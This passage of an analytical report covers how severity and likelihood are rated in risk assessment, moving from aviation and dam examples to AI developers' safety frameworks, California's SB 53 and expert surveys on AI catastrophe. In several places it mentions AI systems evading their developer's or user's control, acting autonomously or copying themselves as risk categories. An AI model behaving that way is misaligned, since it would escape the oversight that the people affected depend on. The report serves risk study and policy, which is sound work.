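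The invented example shows this coarseness. If the rarest category is "less than 1% a year", as in the 1995 NFPA standard, it includes the outcomes with both 100 and 10,000 deaths, although one is about nine times as likely as the other. It would also include a once-in-a-million-years disaster. Mamuji and Etkin reviewed documents, so their survey is better evidence about the methods than about how far individual planners misjudge a rare event.

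Their conclusion and the claim that people overestimate small probabilities could both be true, since a planner might exaggerate the likelihood of a rare disaster on the list and overlook one that isn't on it.

None of these three studies tests a severity criterion. Siefert and Smith looked at how people use the scales, Thomas and colleagues at how matrices rank risks, and Mamuji and Etkin at how planning methods treat rare events. Mamuji and Etkin come closest when they warn that users can interpret "credible" very differently, citing a study of tanker spills in their companion paper. A direct test would have similar groups of assessors rate the same hazards, each group using a different criterion, and compare the ratings with known rates of harm. For rare catastrophes, those rates would have to come from a simulation, because no real record is long enough.

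### The case for keeping the matrix

People who defend the matrix mostly defend it as a way to communicate. The FAA uses it to give offices with different methods a common picture and to help managers compare a new risk with existing ones. An office can analyse a risk by other means and use the matrix only to show the result. Mamuji and Etkin criticise the matrix but accept that it is intuitive and that many communities with little money or expertise find it useful. Siefert and Smith consider it useful for checking that somebody has paid attention to each risk, as long as nobody mistakes it for an objective measurement.

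Critics reply that ease of use can create false confidence. Krisper notes that discussing risks can feel like progress, and that years may pass before anyone learns whether a rating was right. For a catastrophe expected once in 10,000 years, the assessors will almost certainly never find out. SPE reports that Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel put the burden of proof on those who recommend matrices. This seems fair when funding depends on the score alone, but less fair when a team uses the matrix to start a discussion.

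Krisper instead proposes estimating a range for each quantity, simulating many combinations, and plotting how likely losses are to exceed each amount. A manager can then compare the curve with the losses the organisation is willing to accept. This keeps the uncertainty visible and avoids putting a $20 million loss in the same category as a $50 billion one. But the team still needs numbers for rare outcomes, and Krisper accepts that quantitative methods can also miss important factors.

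Replacing the matrix would not correct a mismatched severity and likelihood either. Multiplying 10,000 deaths by 0.1 a year is fully quantitative, but the result is about 900 times too high. A team that keeps the matrix can avoid much of the problem by writing the estimated harm and yearly rate beside each point, with a range for each, then ranking the outcomes by those numbers and using the colours only to present the results.

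## Rating severity without precedent

Estimating a yearly rate for an outcome is hard when it has never happened. Assessors have to rely on other evidence, such as near misses, the individual steps that would lead to a disaster, physical limits on its size, and expert opinion.

### Near misses

In its 2024 guidance, the FAA accepts that some effects of a hazard may have occurred rarely or never. If the hazard has put an aircraft in imminent danger without causing an accident, teams may use that event to predict effects "at all levels of severity".

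In a near miss, most of what has to go wrong for an accident has already gone wrong. If two airliners pass within 50 metres of each other because neither crew saw the other, only luck prevented a collision. A team can tell that a collision was possible without a past example, and can call it Catastrophic because few people survive a mid-air collision between airliners. Nisula's landing is harder to rate because it shows that an overrun could happen, but overruns range from muddy wheels to a total loss. Near misses are therefore better evidence of severity when nearly all accidents of that kind end the same way.

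Near misses are also more common than accidents, which makes them tempting as evidence of likelihood. Suppose an airport has had 100 near-overruns in 20 years and no overruns. By the rule of three, the upper limit on the chance that such an event becomes an overrun is 3 in 100. With five events a year, that allows up to 0.15 overruns a year. But 20 years without an overrun already gave the same limit, 3/20. For $N$ near misses in $T$ years,

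$$\frac{N}{T} \times \frac{3}{N} = \frac{3}{T}$$

The number of near misses cancels out, so counting them doesn't tighten the limit on the accident rate. The team also needs to know something about how near misses turn into accidents, and measuring how much runway each aircraft had left would help. If the 100 aircraft stopped at points spaced evenly along the last 100 metres, a few overruns would be no surprise. If they all had at least 90 metres to spare, an overrun would look much less likely.

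The inference fails when a reliable safeguard, rather than luck, prevented the accident. It also fails when mild and severe accidents have different causes. In 2005, an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. An independent panel later found that BP had mistaken falling personal injury rates for a sign that its US refineries were controlling the risk of fires and explosions, though slips and falls reveal little about that risk.

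People can treat a near miss as proof of safety. Before the space shuttle Challenger broke up in 1986, killing its crew of seven, engineers had found that hot gas was eroding the rubber rings that sealed the booster rockets. The erosion had reached only a third of the depth at which a ring would fail, so NASA officials claimed a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission that investigated, objected that the designers hadn't meant the rings to erode at all.

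### Breaking a disaster into steps

A disaster with no precedent may consist of steps that have each happened separately. A team can estimate its likelihood by multiplying the probabilities of the steps, as in the braking example, provided each one assumes that the earlier steps have happened. For three steps,

$$P(A, B, C) = P(A) \times P(B \mid A) \times P(C \mid A, B)$$

The team then rates the severity of the outcome at the end of the chain. Suppose a dam will fail if an extreme storm fills the reservoir, the spillway gates don't open automatically, and staff can't open them by hand. The team has test results for the gates and the staff, but only from ordinary weather. An extreme storm could also cut the power to the gates and flood the road staff would use to reach them.

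| Step | Using the test results | Allowing for the storm |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme storm, per year | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Gates don't open | 1 in 100 | 1 in 5 |
| Staff can't open them by hand | 1 in 10 | 1 in 2 |
| **Dam fails, per year** | **1 in 1 million** | **1 in 10,000** |

Treating the steps as independent makes the failure look 100 times rarer than it is, as with controls that share a cause. With a credibility floor of 1 in 20,000 a year, a team using the test results would exclude the failure.

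The FAA divides data into analytical, empirical and judgemental, and considers analytical data, which come from calculation or logic, typically the most accurate. That seems too generous to analytical data when a disaster is unprecedented, since the mistaken dam estimate is also a calculation. The FAA does add that quantitative data tend to be more objective only if their assumptions are correct.

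Splitting a disaster into a long chain of steps can make it look unlikely even when each estimate seems reasonable. If a team gives each of ten steps a probability of 80%, the product is about 11%. The same team might have said 50% if asked about the disaster as a whole. A single chain also covers only one route to the disaster. A dam, for example, could be destroyed by an earthquake or a slow leak, among other causes. The team therefore has to add up all the routes, and any route it doesn't list is treated as having zero probability.

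### Upper limits on harm

Even when nobody can say how likely a disaster is, assessors may be able to say how bad it could get. A runway overrun can't kill more people than are on board and in the aircraft's path. For an asteroid, the damage depends largely on size, and astronomers can count objects of each size without waiting for one to hit Earth. Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in RAND's *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, give these rough figures:

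| Diameter of the object | Area devastated | Average interval between impacts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | a city | 100 years |
| 300 metres | a country | 100,000 years |
| 3,000 metres | the world | 10 million years |

If astronomers discover a 300-metre asteroid on course to hit Earth, officials can plan for it to destroy a country but not the world, even though no asteroid has ever destroyed a country.

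A limit applies only to the kind of damage used to calculate it. About 26,000 years ago, a giant eruption at Taupō in New Zealand produced pyroclastic flows, which are fast, extremely hot mixtures of gas, ash and rock. Their deposits cover about 8,000 square kilometres, and Willis and colleagues expect such flows to kill everyone in their path. In a region with 100 people per square kilometre, the flows could kill about 800,000. But the researchers consider the local damage from such eruptions much smaller than the global risk from sulphur gases, which can cool the climate for years. A limit of 800,000 deaths for the whole eruption would leave out deaths from the colder climate.

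Other limits are too high to be useful. Nobody can easily rule out that a nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone. If assessors rated hazards by such limits, both would go in the top category, along with many far less plausible disasters.

### Fixed thresholds

Assessors can fix several levels of harm and ask experts for the exceedance rate at each, instead of choosing one outcome to rate. For a laboratory that handles dangerous viruses, the levels might be 10, 1,000 and 1 million deaths. Each expert privately estimates how often an accident there would kill at least that many people. The organiser checks that nobody has given a higher rate for a higher threshold, which would be impossible. The experts then compare their reasons and revise their estimates, which the organiser combines into a few points on a curve.

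A numerical threshold removes some arguments about wording. Johansen and Rausand, in *Ambiguity in Risk Assessment* (2014), use the term *linguistic ambiguity* for a statement with more than one reasonable interpretation. "Worst credible outcome" fits that description, while "at least 1,000 deaths" leaves much less room for interpretation.

The experts may still disagree about the rate, and the way the organiser combines their answers can decide the rating. Suppose one expert estimates 1 in 1,000 a year and another 1 in a million. The ordinary average is about 1 in 2,000, while the geometric mean, the square root of the two rates multiplied together, is about 1 in 32,000. With a floor of 1 in 20,000, the outcome is credible only if the organiser uses the ordinary average. The organiser should therefore choose the method before seeing the answers.

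### How far informed forecasters disagree

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022, shows how large such disagreements can be. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), recruited 89 experts on global risks and 80 *superforecasters*, generalists with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants first made their own forecasts, then discussed them with others of their own type. FRI then merged groups of experts with groups of superforecasters for another round of debate and revision. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

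The Forecasting Research Institute defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. Its *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the median forecasts for 2100. The yearly rates in this table assume the risk stays constant over the 78 years to 2100.

| Group | Catastrophe by 2100 | Per year | Extinction by 2100 | Per year |
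|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 20% | 1 in 350 | 6% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Superforecasters | 9% | 1 in 830 | 1% | 1 in 7,800 |

With a probability floor of 1 in 2,000 a year, the experts' worst credible outcome is extinction, while the superforecasters' is the death of a tenth of humanity. The floor and definitions are the same for both groups, so the difference comes entirely from their estimates.

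Those figures combine all causes. FRI found the two groups most similar on nuclear war, but a reader who commented on the announcement quoted median estimates for extinction from that cause of 0.55% among the experts and 0.074% in the other group. The gap is less than half a percentage point, but the experts' estimate is about seven times higher. If a scenario needed a probability of at least 1 in 20,000 a year to count as credible, extinction by nuclear war would qualify only on the experts' estimate.

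Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially moved the other in four months of discussion, despite incentives to share their best arguments. Participants who gave high estimates for one hazard also tended to give high estimates for others, which suggests that their answers reflected a general outlook as well as the facts about each hazard. A later Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who already disagreed about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, about 170 times the sceptics' 0.12%.

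The experts may also have been unusually worried to begin with. About 42% of them, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members work on extinction risks. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, against 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may not have been typical of their fields.

The format of the question also affects estimates. When FRI surveyed the public, people who stated extinction risks as odds, such as "1 in 10,000", gave estimates about a million times lower than people who used percentages. An FRI employee thought the tournament's participants would be less susceptible, because most experts had already formed a view and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times weaker could change which outcomes count as credible.

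By 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that experts and superforecasters had been almost equally accurate, and that short-term accuracy did not correlate significantly with views on long-term risk. These scores therefore give no basis for choosing between extinction risk estimates of 6% and 1%.

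Individual participants did no better than simple rules that predicted no change or extended the current trend. FRI points out that these rules did well partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that didn't happen. Similarly, someone who always predicts no disaster will have a perfect record until one happens. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, which is a reason to consult many people, although the evidence comes from short-term questions.

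### Ranges and curves

When estimates differ this much, a single figure hides the disagreement. *Evaluation of the Transport Airplane Risk Assessment Methodology* (2022), a US National Academies report, raised a similar concern about the method the FAA uses when deciding whether to order repairs for a fault discovered in airliners already in service. It found that the FAA's guidance considered only a *point estimate*, a single figure for the risk, and recommended that the agency write a protocol within 18 months for taking uncertainty into account.

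The National Academies would keep the point estimate but show a range around it. Officials can accept the risk with reasonable confidence if the whole range falls below the agency's risk guideline, and reject it if the whole range is above. If the range crosses the guideline, they need to take special care, even when the point estimate is below it. They could collect more data and refine the model, or rely more on safety margins and backup systems.

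The range should reflect all the uncertain inputs together. FAA analysts sometimes tested their results by changing one input at a time, which can miss most of the uncertainty. If a risk estimate is the product of three inputs, each of which might be three times too low, correcting one input triples the estimate, but correcting all three multiplies it by 27.

The National Academies were writing about risk as a whole, but teams can report severity the same way. For the dam, a team might write "probably about 20 deaths, with a 5% chance of more than 2,000" instead of choosing one category. A team with estimates for several thresholds can draw an exceedance curve, with lines above and below it to show the uncertainty.

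Readers can still misinterpret a range. One commenter on the tournament thought the 95% interval for the superforecasters' extinction estimate looked narrow, since its upper end was only twice its lower end. Another explained that the interval was for the group's median and didn't reflect how uncertain each forecaster was. Forecasters who each said they knew almost nothing could produce an equally narrow interval if they gave similar estimates.

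### RAND's comparison of six hazards

In December 2022, Congress passed a law requiring an assessment of global catastrophic risk. Willis and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, carried it out for the Department of Homeland Security. They had to compare asteroids and comets, supervolcanoes, pandemics, climate change, nuclear war and AI, which have little in common except that each might cause a global disaster.

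They considered four kinds of harm for each hazard instead of giving it a single severity rating: deaths, damage to ecosystems, disruption of economies and governments, and the loss of human capabilities, such as health and control over one's surroundings. They included more than deaths because a disaster that kills comparatively few people could still bring civil society to a halt. For the other three, they considered how intense the damage would be, how far it would spread and how long it would last.

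Their scale for deaths has four levels: millions or fewer, tens of millions, hundreds of millions, and billions or more. The worst outcome in the invented example, with 10,000 deaths, would fall in the lowest level. The scale separates outcomes that would all share the top category if three deaths were enough to reach it. The top level still covers everything from the death of a quarter of humanity to extinction, but elsewhere in their framework the researchers distinguish between catastrophe, the collapse of civilisation and extinction.

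They gave probabilities where they had enough evidence. They put the yearly probability of a supereruption, the largest class of volcanic eruption, at about 1 in 15,000. For nuclear war this century, they found published estimates ranging from negligible to more than 80%. They didn't compare the hazards mainly by such figures, because the evidence was often sparse and the causes were so different that a common number would leave out too much. They also doubted that structured surveys of experts would work for very new or poorly understood risks, where assessors have few alternatives.

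The researchers warn against confusing low confidence with low probability. Low confidence means new evidence could easily move the estimate up or down. Their summary chart replaces the usual axes of severity and likelihood with the geographic extent of the consequences and the quality of the evidence. An official can use it to see where research is most needed, but not to calculate which hazard deserves the most money.

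### Should a very uncertain rating drive decisions?

People who favour precaution argue that nobody can learn from a disaster that ends everything, so waiting for firm evidence may mean waiting too long. Governments adopted a version of this principle for the environment in the 1992 Rio Declaration. They agreed that where damage could be serious or irreversible, a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective protection.

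The two possible mistakes also have very different consequences. If TEPCO had built higher defences at Fukushima Daiichi and no tsunami had come, it would have wasted some money. Instead it waited for more research, and it lost three reactors when a tsunami came.

Critics object that this reasoning lets any imaginable disaster take priority. Suppose somebody describes a way a physics experiment might kill all 8 billion people on Earth. If the probability is 1 in a million a year, the expected loss is 8,000 deaths a year. If it is 1 in a billion, the expected loss is 8 deaths a year. No data can distinguish between these probabilities, so whether the experiment counted as a major public danger would depend on a guess. Anyone could also raise the figure by counting the future generations who would never be born.

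Precaution can also support opposite choices. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that a strict precautionary rule forbids every option, because doing nothing has risks too. A government that rejects a new vaccine for fear of an unknown side effect leaves people exposed to the disease.

The disagreement is partly moral. Willis and colleagues describe the view that governments should prioritize likely harms that already affect people, especially vulnerable people, over improbable threats to humanity's future. Opponents find this view too parochial. The researchers don't take a side but look for measures that people with different values could support, such as helping communities become resilient to both ordinary and much larger disasters.

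The certainty required of a severity rating should depend on the cost and risks of the decision it supports. A very uncertain rating can justify research and cheap precautions, such as searching the sky for asteroids, but it is a poor basis for ranking hazards or for taking an expensive measure that creates dangers of its own.

Assessors can also exclude disasters that are only imaginable by requiring a chain of steps leading to the disaster, each of which has happened before or can be tested. The dam failure would pass, because storms, stuck gates and flooded roads have all happened before. The physics experiment would fail until someone explained how it could cause deaths. This test could exclude a real danger that nobody yet understands, so assessors should record what they rejected and which step was missing, and reopen the case if evidence for that step appears.

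## Severity scales in AI risk guidance and law

Most AI developers and lawmakers choose a level of harm in advance and ask whether a system could contribute to harm on that scale. They rarely rate how severe a particular AI failure would be.

This reverses the worst credible criterion, because assessors fix the harm and check whether it is likely enough to count, instead of fixing the floor and looking for the harm. If $X$ is the harm, $T$ the threshold and $c$ the floor, the test is whether

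$$P(X \geq T) \geq c$$

When this is true, the worst credible outcome is at least as bad as $T$, so the two methods agree, but the threshold gives only a yes or no. In the invented example, an event that kills more than 50 people happens once in 1,000 years. With a threshold of 50 deaths, the event counts if the floor is 1 in 2,000 a year and doesn't count if the floor is 1 in 100 a year. Either answer would be the same if the worst outcome killed 200 people instead of 10,000.

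### What developers promise to prevent

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, AI companies agreed to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks from their most advanced systems. A company usually sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and describes the safeguards it will add when a system reaches one. The frameworks address severity through the harms that the thresholds are meant to prevent.

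Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, compared twelve of these documents. Four of them show how much the wording varies:

| Company | Harm described | Closest criterion |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Worst credible, as a threshold |
| xAI | "more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages" from certain attacks | Worst credible, as a threshold |
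| Meta | A list of outcomes, including widespread economic damage from fraud and scams | Worst credible, from a fixed list |
| Google DeepMind | "heightened risk of severe harm", without defining either term | Too vague to tell |

These wordings come from the 2025 versions, and companies revise their frameworks often. Anthropic, for instance, replaced its policy in February 2026, after the assessment closed.

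OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible and meets other conditions. This sets a minimum level of credibility, but "plausible", like "credible" in the older standards, has no numerical threshold. None of the four companies judges severity by the most probable outcome. If they did, nearly every system would pass, because most uses of an AI system harm nobody.

Cohere, a smaller developer, comes closest to relying on the historical record. It left out risks from AI systems that act autonomously or copy themselves, saying that studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity". Dropping an outcome because the evidence is weak confuses low confidence with low probability, a mistake RAND's researchers warned about.

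Some companies also measure harm against what other systems could already do. Meta's strictest rule applies only if its model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. OpenAI and Anthropic included clauses that let them consider competitors' weaker safeguards. If five companies each sell a system that could help with the same attack, no system uniquely enables it, and each company can argue that its own adds little to the danger. The attack would still kill just as many people.

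### A harm without a probability

Stelling and colleagues at the risk management group SaferAI scored each framework on 65 criteria. A score of 0% meant a company hadn't mentioned the subject, 10% that it had barely acknowledged it, and 100% that it had met the highest standard. Overall scores ran from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

Several criteria concerned *risk tolerance*, the most risk a company is willing to accept. For describing a tolerance in words, Meta scored 75%, OpenAI and xAI at least 50%, and Google DeepMind 10%. No company stated its tolerance as a severity multiplied by a probability, but Meta received 10% credit for hoping that researchers would get better at quantifying risk, and OpenAI received 10% for putting numbers on severe harm.

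OpenAI's definition specifies thousands of deaths or grave injuries but not what probability of that harm is acceptable. A company could apply it while accepting a 1 in 10 chance or only a 1 in a million chance. Outsiders can't tell which, so they can't check whether the safeguards are strong enough.

Asking companies to multiply probability by severity may be stricter than necessary. A company could instead promise to keep the chance of 1,000 deaths below one limit and the chance of a million deaths below a much lower one. None of the twelve frameworks included such limits either.

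The scores cover only written commitments, so a careful company that publishes little would score badly. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that scoring involves judgement, and that SaferAI had helped one of the twelve companies, G42, write its framework. Anyone can check that no probability is stated, but the exact percentages are harder to verify.

### Thresholds in law

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework and set thresholds for capabilities that could pose a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack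 or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control.

The definition sets a threshold for harm but gives no numerical minimum for probability. It requires a risk to be "foreseeable", which excludes outcomes nobody could anticipate, and "material", which excludes trivial risks. A developer and a prosecutor could agree that a system has a 1 in 5,000 chance of killing 60 people in a year and still disagree about whether the law covers it.

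The threshold applies to each incident, so if criminals used a model for 20 separate thefts of $100 million each, none would reach it, even though the total would be $2 billion. The law also disregards information from a model if people could find much the same information elsewhere, which resembles the companies' comparisons with existing systems.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, with a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law. The difference between 50 and 100 hardly matters for a rare catastrophe, because an outcome that kills thousands passes either threshold.

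Under SB 53, a developer that breaks its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation. This may discourage developers from setting precise limits, because regulators can test a statement such as "we accept a 1 in 10,000 chance of 1,000 deaths a year" much more easily than a promise to avoid "severe harm."

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to ordinary risk assessment. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, which defines systemic risk partly by "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, rights or society. Signatories estimate the probability and severity of harm, and can express the result in words, in a matrix or in numbers.

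The code names four kinds of risk that signatories must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Signatories therefore can't leave out a whole category, but the code doesn't specify which outcome within a category to rate. A signatory could rate the severity of loss of control by human extinction or by an hour's disruption at a data centre, and assign a probability that fits the chosen outcome. According to Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, the code calls for "state of the art" methods without defining them, and experts don't agree on what they are.

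### Older methods applied to AI

Researchers have tried to fill this gap with methods from other industries. In *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management* (2022), Barrett and colleagues proposed ways to include catastrophic risks in the AI guidance that NIST, the US standards agency, was then drafting. Koessler and Schuett reviewed ten techniques from other safety-critical industries in *Risk Assessment at AGI Companies* (2023), including scenario analysis, expert panels and the risk matrix.

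AI risk frameworks that adopt older scoring methods can have the same problems as those methods. NVIDIA's framework, for example, defines risk as "likelihood x severity x observability", which is similar to a product engineers have long used to rank component failures. If the three numbers are only ranks, multiplying them can put risks in the wrong order, as it did for the three deadly outcomes in the invented example.

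*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) modifies a method that nuclear engineers use to trace how faults could combine to damage a reactor and to estimate how often that would happen. Engineers can often base these estimates on the failure rates of parts such as pumps and valves. AI systems have no such parts, so the paper's version relies on broad bands of severity and likelihood.

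Assessors start with one feature of the system, such as its planning ability, its knowledge of biology or its access to the internet. They imagine that feature at the highest level plausible for the system, keep everything else fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They consider harm from the system doing a task badly and also harm from it doing a task well, such as designing a weapon. A record of past malfunctions would be of little use in assessing harm from tasks done well.

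Assessors then write out the steps from the feature to the harm and multiply the probabilities, as in the dam example. Suppose there is a 1 in 2 chance that a system can help with an attack, a 1 in 50 chance that somebody then misuses it, and a 1 in 5 chance that the misuse kills at least one person. The probability of at least one death is then 1 in 500. If only 1 in 50 cases of misuse would kill 700 people or more, the probability of that outcome is 1 in 5,000. Wisakanto and colleagues have assessors estimate the likelihood of the specific severity level, so they would assign 1 in 5,000 to the outcome with 700 or more deaths.

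### Six levels of severity

The severity scale runs from a single death to the loss of a large part of humanity. Each level also has thresholds for other kinds of harm, such as unemployment, environmental damage and social disruption.

| Level | Deaths, at least | Damage, at least | Reference example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, Marginal but non-trivial | 1 | $10 million | A bad multi-car crash |
| 2, Tragic | 20 | $200 million | A plane crash |
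| 3, Severe | 700 | $7 billion | Hurricane Katrina |
| 4, Devastating | 40,000 | $40 billion | The Iraq War |
| 5, Extreme | 3.5 million | $35 trillion | The Second World War |
| 6, Globally catastrophic | 500 million | $400 trillion | A third world war |

The death thresholds above the first are rounded products of successive Fibonacci numbers: 21, then 21 × 34, then 21 × 34 × 55, and so on. The steps therefore get larger, with level 2 covering a 35-fold range of deaths and level 5 a roughly 140-fold range. Wisakanto and colleagues chose this progression because harm from AI could spread through society, but it isn't a measurement of how that harm spreads. They picked a starting point that gave practical levels.

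At four of the six levels, one death corresponds to $10 million in damage. At level 4 it corresponds to $1 million, which looks like a missing zero. Hurricane Katrina is the example for level 3, but it did about $125 billion in damage, which puts it in level 4 on the published figures. It would fit level 3 if the level 4 threshold were $400 billion.

The past events in the last column help assessors judge the size of a harm, but assessors can also rate harms that have never happened. The scale therefore doesn't apply the historical-record criterion.

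The likelihood levels have their own reference examples, from rolling a six to being dealt a royal flush. Each level covers a factor of ten, down to 1 in 100 million. The lowest level, for things like perpetual motion machines, starts at 1 in a trillion, so no level covers a probability of 1 in a billion.

### Choosing the highest risk

A matrix converts each pair of levels into a risk level from 0 to 9. The invented example illustrates this conversion and shows how the result depends on the period the assessors choose. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest a period of one or five years.

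| Outcome | Severity level | Probability in 1 year | Risk level | Probability in 5 years | Risk level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 death | 1 | 1 in 110 | 3 | 1 in 23 | 4 |
| 100 deaths | 2 | 1 in 1,100 | 3 | 1 in 220 | 4 |
| 10,000 deaths | 3 | 1 in 10,000 | 4 | 1 in 2,000 | 4 |

Over one year, the worst outcome correctly has the highest risk level, since it accounts for most of the expected deaths. Over five years, all three outcomes tie, even though their risks relative to each other haven't changed, because the two milder outcomes have moved into higher likelihood bands and the worst has stayed in the same one.

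Assessors keep the highest risk level among the scenarios for each feature. If team members still disagree after discussing their reasons, the team uses the highest estimate, which is more cautious than an average. As with the FAA's air traffic panels, nobody has to choose one outcome in advance, so the method doesn't use any of the three criteria for the final rating. However, assessors still consider only "plausible" scenarios.

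When assessors examine how two features interact, they are instructed to record "the highest estimated HSL and LL", meaning the severity and likelihood levels. A team might take the highest of each separately, which would bring back the mismatch between severity and likelihood. In the attack example, the team would combine the severity of 700 deaths with the 1 in 500 chance of any death and get risk level 5 instead of 4.

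The matrix is also coarse. Risk level 8 includes both a 1 in 10 chance of 40,000 deaths and a 1 in 1,000 chance of 500 million, although the second has 125 times as many expected deaths. A separate table counts the scenarios in each cell, so readers can see whether a high rating comes from one scenario or 30. The tool was an early test version in 2025, and its creators had not yet shown that separate teams using it would reach similar ratings.

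### A probability for every level

Assessors can spread probability across the whole severity scale instead of choosing one level. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to do this for 24 kinds of AI risk over the five years to late 2030. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic.

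The study ran for three rounds between September and November 2025. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk was rated by between 34 and 163 experts. After each round they saw how the others had answered and why, and could change their own ratings. About 79% of the experts completed all three rounds.

They considered two futures. In the first, "business as usual", governments and companies do nothing new about AI risks. In the second, they take practical, cost-effective measures. These were the five risks with the highest average severity in the first future:

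| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | With practical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | at least 5% |

"Competitive dynamics" means developers or states racing to release unsafe systems. "Dangerous capabilities" covers abilities such as deception or weapons design, whether harm comes from misuse or from the system itself. Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. With practical measures, all 24 still had at least a 5% chance.

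The first three risks have the same mean severity, but the chance of catastrophe is about five percentage points lower for competitive dynamics than for dangerous capabilities. Averaging also gives the step from minor to substantial the same weight as the step from severe to catastrophic, although the second step can represent far more deaths.

With the full distribution, a reader can apply any credibility floor afterwards. A 5% chance over five years is about 1 in 100 a year, well above a floor of 1 in 2,000 a year. With that floor, the worst credible outcome is catastrophic for all 24 risks, even with practical measures, so the criterion would put them all in the top category and couldn't rank them. A floor of 1 in 30 a year, the literal reading of the FAA's air traffic manual, corresponds to about 16% over five years. Under business as usual, the first four risks in the table would meet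 that floor, but false information wouldn't.

### What counted as a catastrophe

The probabilities are high partly because the definition of a catastrophe is broad. It includes any event that causes more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or an intangible harm on a similar scale, such as the global collapse of democracy.

The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. At the $10 million per death that Wisakanto and colleagues generally use, a million deaths would equal $10 trillion, or 100 times the financial threshold. Hurricane Katrina would rate as severe on the Delphi scale by its death toll but catastrophic by its cost. The experts also rated harm over five years, so anyone who added up the losses could reach the $100 billion threshold at $20 billion a year, without a single disaster.

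Saeri and colleagues recognise that the different kinds of harm may not be equivalent, and that experts may have focused on whichever was easiest to picture. They first set the financial threshold at $10 billion, then raised it after a trial because some risks already cost more than that every year. But they left the top of the severe level at $10 billion, so a loss of $50 billion falls between the two levels.

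Earlier forecasting exercises, which defined a catastrophe as roughly 800 million deaths, put the chance from AI by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%. The two sets of figures don't contradict each other, since they describe different events. The same word covers very different amounts of harm in other documents too, as a single accident with 60 deaths shows:

| Scale or definition | How it classes 60 deaths | Where the top level starts |
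|---|---|---|
| FAA, agency-wide | Catastrophic | 3 deaths |
| SB 53 | Above the threshold | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Below severe harm | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries |
| Saeri and colleagues | Substantial, level 3 of 5 | More than 1 million deaths |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Tragic, level 2 of 6 | 500 million deaths |
| RAND | Lowest of 4 levels | Billions of deaths |

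The Delphi percentages shouldn't be added together, because the risk categories overlap and one disaster could set off another. An AI-designed virus, for example, could count as both a weapon and a dangerous capability. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85%. But if the same few disasters lay behind all the estimates, the combined chance might be little higher than the largest single estimate, about 22%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask for a combined probability.

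The averages can also hide disagreement. If four of five experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% and the fifth puts it at 85%, the mean is 21%, which none of them believes. The panel disagreed most about the probability of the catastrophic level, so the spread of the estimates matters as much as the mean.

The experts specialise in AI risk and have no record of accurate forecasts on these questions. Some volunteered, so, like the experts in the 2022 tournament, they may already have been unusually worried. "Practical measures" was also vague, so experts may have imagined different policies. The percentages are best read as a record of what these specialists believed in late 2025. They are evidence that specialists don't regard catastrophe as remote, and weaker evidence that weapons are riskier than power centralisation, because the confidence intervals for those two overlap heavily.

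### Problems that nobody has solved

Jackson and colleagues drew on a workshop with 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity and risk modelling. They focused on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some forms of loss of control, and found basic problems with estimating the risk of each.

The hardest part of estimating the severity of an AI catastrophe is checking whether the estimate is right. Insurers can compare a flood model with flood records, but the AI catastrophes that modellers most want to predict haven't happened, and records of the incidents that have happened are patchy. Researchers can test parts of a model, for instance by measuring how much better novice hackers do with an AI system than without one. If the result matched the model, it would support that step in the chain of events but not the estimate of the final death toll.

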